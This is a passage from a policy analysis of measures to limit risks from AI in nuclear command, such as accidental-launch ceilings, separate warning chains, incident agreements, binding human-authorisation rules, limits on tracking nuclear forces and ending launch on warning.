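Horowitz warns that such openness might help a rival make its own AI more effective. He thinks the easiest measures to share would resemble permissive action links, the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a weapon, because they make weapons safer without making them more capable. It isn't clear what the software equivalent would be. One candidate is a shared library of past false alarms that each country could use to test its programs, although the records might reveal how well a country's sensors work.

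A state could show that people make its launch decisions by inviting foreign officers to watch its staff receive a false alarm, question it and reject it. The visitors would learn that people can intervene, but the state could have staged the drill and might use different software in a war. Rivals may put more trust in conversations they intercept. If officers talk for several minutes before every practice launch, the state probably isn't rehearsing an automatic launch. It should announce such exercises in advance, since NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise alarmed Soviet officers by rehearsing nuclear release.

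### Measures that reach further

Even if all these remedies worked, they would mainly reassure rivals about launches that nobody chose. Other measures address different fears, and some are much easier to check than a promise about software.

| Measure | Fear it addresses | Who gives up most | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the chance of accidental launch | Machine launch or false warning | States with poor sensors or plans for early launch | Hardly |
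| Separate warning chains must agree | False warning | States with only one kind of sensor | The sensors, but not the rule |
| Agreement on autonomous incidents | An accident that looks like an attack | States that send drones near rival forces | Partly, by watching behaviour |
| Binding law on human authorisation | Machine launch or automated threat | States that fear decapitation | Hardly |
| Restraint in tracking and attacking nuclear forces | Deliberate disarming strike | The state that tracks best | Partly |
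| More survivable forces | Deliberate strike or false warning | The state that pays for them | Mostly |
| An end to launch on warning | False warning | States that depend on silos | Only if hardware changes |

### A ceiling on accidental launches

American regulators already use numerical limits for civilian reactors. A 1975 study traced the chains of failures that could release radiation and estimated how likely they were. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan modelled their proposal on this kind of rule, with a ceiling of one in 10 million per year on the probability of an accidental launch. They favour a numerical limit because it applies to any technology, from floppy disks to the newest AI.

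This ceiling is very hard to meet. Even with alert officers, the risk in the earlier example of a false threat was five times the ceiling, and that example covered only one way a launch could happen by mistake. If ten such ways shared the ceiling equally, each would have to stay at or below one in 100 million per year. The state could barely achieve this if false threats came once a century instead of once a decade, and if officers missed one in 100 of them instead of one in 20.

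This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that one false threat in 10,000 is realistic enough to deceive the other systems, the officers and the leader. Even with one false threat per century, that adds a one in a million chance of a mistaken launch each year, ten times the ceiling for all causes combined.

Nobody could confirm the result from experience, because being 95 per cent confident of meeting the ceiling would take about 30 million years without an accident. A calculated figure might also make commanders complacent. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that US Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its command procedures and weapons may already give commanders false confidence.

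To check the calculation, a rival would need to see the whole list of possible failures, which would reveal the system's weak points. States would probably do the calculation in private and publish only a total, which others would have little reason to believe. The calculation could still help a government find its weakest safeguard. Saltini and Pan think it would be worth attempting even if the lowest achievable risk turned out to be too high, because that result would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

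### Separate chains of warning

Reactor regulators used numbers but also kept the older practice of layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. The equivalent for nuclear warning would be to require agreement between different kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) and between the separate software and officers assigned to each kind. One team might train a program on satellite data while another team trained one on radar data, without sharing simulated attacks. Different officers would review each program's results, and the leader would see both assessments instead of one combined score. Without that separation, shared errors could undo most of the benefit of a second sensor.

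Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might hold back any recommendation to strike until both warning chains agree. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, three research groups are preparing specific options for AI safety in nuclear operations.

The main objection is that an attacker could exploit the rule by blinding the radars first. The two chains would then never agree, and the victim might lose its silo missiles while waiting. A state could make an exception for blinded radars, but then a radar breakdown and a false satellite alarm could together produce a launch. The rule is therefore much safer for a state that could still retaliate after waiting.

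Some states lack two good kinds of warning sensor. A richer country could share its data with them, though a frightened government might not trust data from the country it suspects of attacking. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but they never opened it.

### Incidents with autonomous systems

Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement set up ways for the two navies to notify each other and share information, so that they were less likely to misread a ship's type or purpose. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

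Suppose an American underwater drone following a Chinese missile submarine malfunctions and hits it. Leaders in Beijing might suspect the start of a campaign against their submarines. Under an agreement like Horowitz's, Washington might have told them beforehand that it was operating drones in the area, and it would report the collision immediately. But an accident caused by software is hard to prove, and an attacker would also claim one. Washington could make its account more believable by withdrawing its other drones from the area.

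Captains in 1972 could see each other's ships, but outsiders can't see how autonomous a drone is. So it would make sense to apply the rules to every uncrewed vehicle, whatever its software. The agreement could, for example, set minimum distances and ban simulated attacks. Su and colleagues also favour limits on behaviour, because they think states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on useful capabilities. They suggest building on a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters in the Western Pacific, which both China and the United States joined.

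The United States and China could negotiate this through the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. However, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to discuss how the two countries would notify each other of incidents.

Horowitz acknowledges that such an agreement would work best in peacetime. It would make an accident less likely to be mistaken for a surprise attack, but it wouldn't make a real surprise attack harder to carry out.

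### Making the promise binding

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, recommends in *Responsible by Design* (2025) that states agree "at a legally binding level" to keep the decision to authorise nuclear use under human control. The commission would accept either national policy declarations or an international agreement.

A national declaration can be legally binding, even though governments often change their policies. In 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A government that wanted to avoid being bound could word its declaration as a description of current policy.

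*Responsible by Design*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists "preventing AI integration into nuclear decision-making" among the commission's red lines. The commission's actual recommendation is much narrower, covering only the decision to authorise nuclear use. A treaty with the recommendation's wording would be harder to abandon than the Biden–Xi sentence, but it would cover no more of the process and be no easier to verify.

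Some countries without nuclear weapons may object too. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these countries worried that a principle of human control might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states couldn't evade the ban by calling such vehicles conventional. Rivals could check compliance partly from the outside, because an uncrewed bomber has no cockpit and Russia's Poseidon torpedo is far bigger than an ordinary one. But Russia would probably have to give up Poseidon, and the United States and China might have to accept limits on drones they want for conventional war.

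### Restraint in tracking and attacking nuclear forces

Limits on tracking most directly address the fear of a deliberate disarming strike, because they could keep the damage from the victim's surviving weapons (F) high. Lin thinks states are very unlikely to agree to them. Each would have to give up AI that improves its ability to strike first, without being able to check that the other had done the same. Tracking software also often has other uses. Su and colleagues cite an Australian, British and American trial of AI on sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that captured images of an American naval base. Navies need to find attack submarines as well as missile submarines, and countries use satellite images to count each other's silos for arms control.

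States might find it easier to agree on where they will operate. They could keep anti-submarine drones out of certain waters near a rival's bases and promise not to follow missile submarines leaving port. If a keep-out zone cut an attacker's chance of sinking each of four submarines from 90 to 50 per cent, the chance of sinking all four would fall from 66 to about 6 per cent.

The defender could police the zone with its own sonar and patrols, though it might miss a quiet intruder. An attacker could also break the rule at the last moment. But if it had to send dozens of drones into the zone first, the defender might get hours of warning of a strike that would otherwise have come without any. The rule could also cause false alarms if one drone strayed into the zone, which is another reason to have an incident channel.

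In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could cause harm. A similar agreement today might ban cyber intrusions into nuclear command, but a state that found an intruder might not know whom to blame. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* warns that even non-state groups can now launch cyberattacks that might disrupt nuclear command and early warning. A deal between Washington and Moscow also would not bind other countries, such as Ukraine, whose drones hit Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025.

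The United States would probably give up the most, because it has invested heavily in finding enemy submarines and launchers. American supporters of damage limitation would object that if deterrence failed, restraint could lead to millions more deaths. That is a serious objection if American forces could destroy most of a rival's weapons, which the studies Glaser introduced give reason to doubt. Tracking could also start an arms race, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns, and so create more weapons to track.

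### What a state can do alone

Lin advises states to limit the risks from their own AI rather than rely on mutual agreements for this kind of safety. In his view, a nuclear use of AI is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against known facts, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets most of these tests, but software that classifies a possible attack fails most of them. Officers could still work without the attack-classification software, though, if they had direct access to the sensor data.

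Shanahan wants leaders to review both nuclear command and the conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside it that influence nuclear decisions.

A state can also build forces that are harder to destroy, which addresses the fear of a deliberate strike without requiring anyone to trust a promise. But rivals may see some of these forces as a new threat. Submarines near a rival's coast, for example, can hide from attack but can also hit silos at very short notice. Decoys, tunnels, spare command posts and submarine patrols farther from the coast would be less threatening, but a poor state might find launch on warning or automation cheaper.

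More survivable forces also give leaders more time to decide. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts issued an appeal that called for longer decision times, among other measures. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* discusses the appeal and supports such practical steps, partly because AI is already too widespread for states to reduce it as they can reduce warheads. Kimball goes further and wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

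Unlike a pledge, a decision to stop launching on warning can prevent a war even if no rival believes it. If a president would really wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, a false alarm could not cause an American launch, whatever Moscow thought of American policy.

How much a state risks by waiting out an attack before retaliating depends on how many of its warheads would survive. A state with 400 warheads in silos and 400 on submarines at sea could lose every silo and still retaliate with 400 warheads, which few attackers would find much more tolerable than 800. But a state with 100 warheads in silos and ten at sea would be left with ten. Its leaders would have good reason to fear a surprise attack, and an attacker who knew they would wait might be more tempted to strike.

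Lin notes that a state could also remove the pressure for early launch by getting rid of its silo missiles. He doesn't say whether the United States should. Attacking the roughly 400 American silos with two warheads each would take about 800 warheads, nearly half of what Russia has deployed. Without the silos, an attacker could concentrate on a few bases and the submarines at sea, which would be dangerous if those submarines ever became easy to find.

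A state that kept its silos could make early launch physically impossible, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. Inspectors could check this, but in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Changing only the launch orders wouldn't start such a race, but outsiders couldn't verify the change.

Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning or launch-under-attack plans seem to be growing more committed to them. The United States could probably accept the risk of giving up early launch first, because of its submarines. For China to do the same, its leaders would need to believe that enough of its missile trucks and submarines would survive an attack, which depends partly on how far the United States goes in tracking them.
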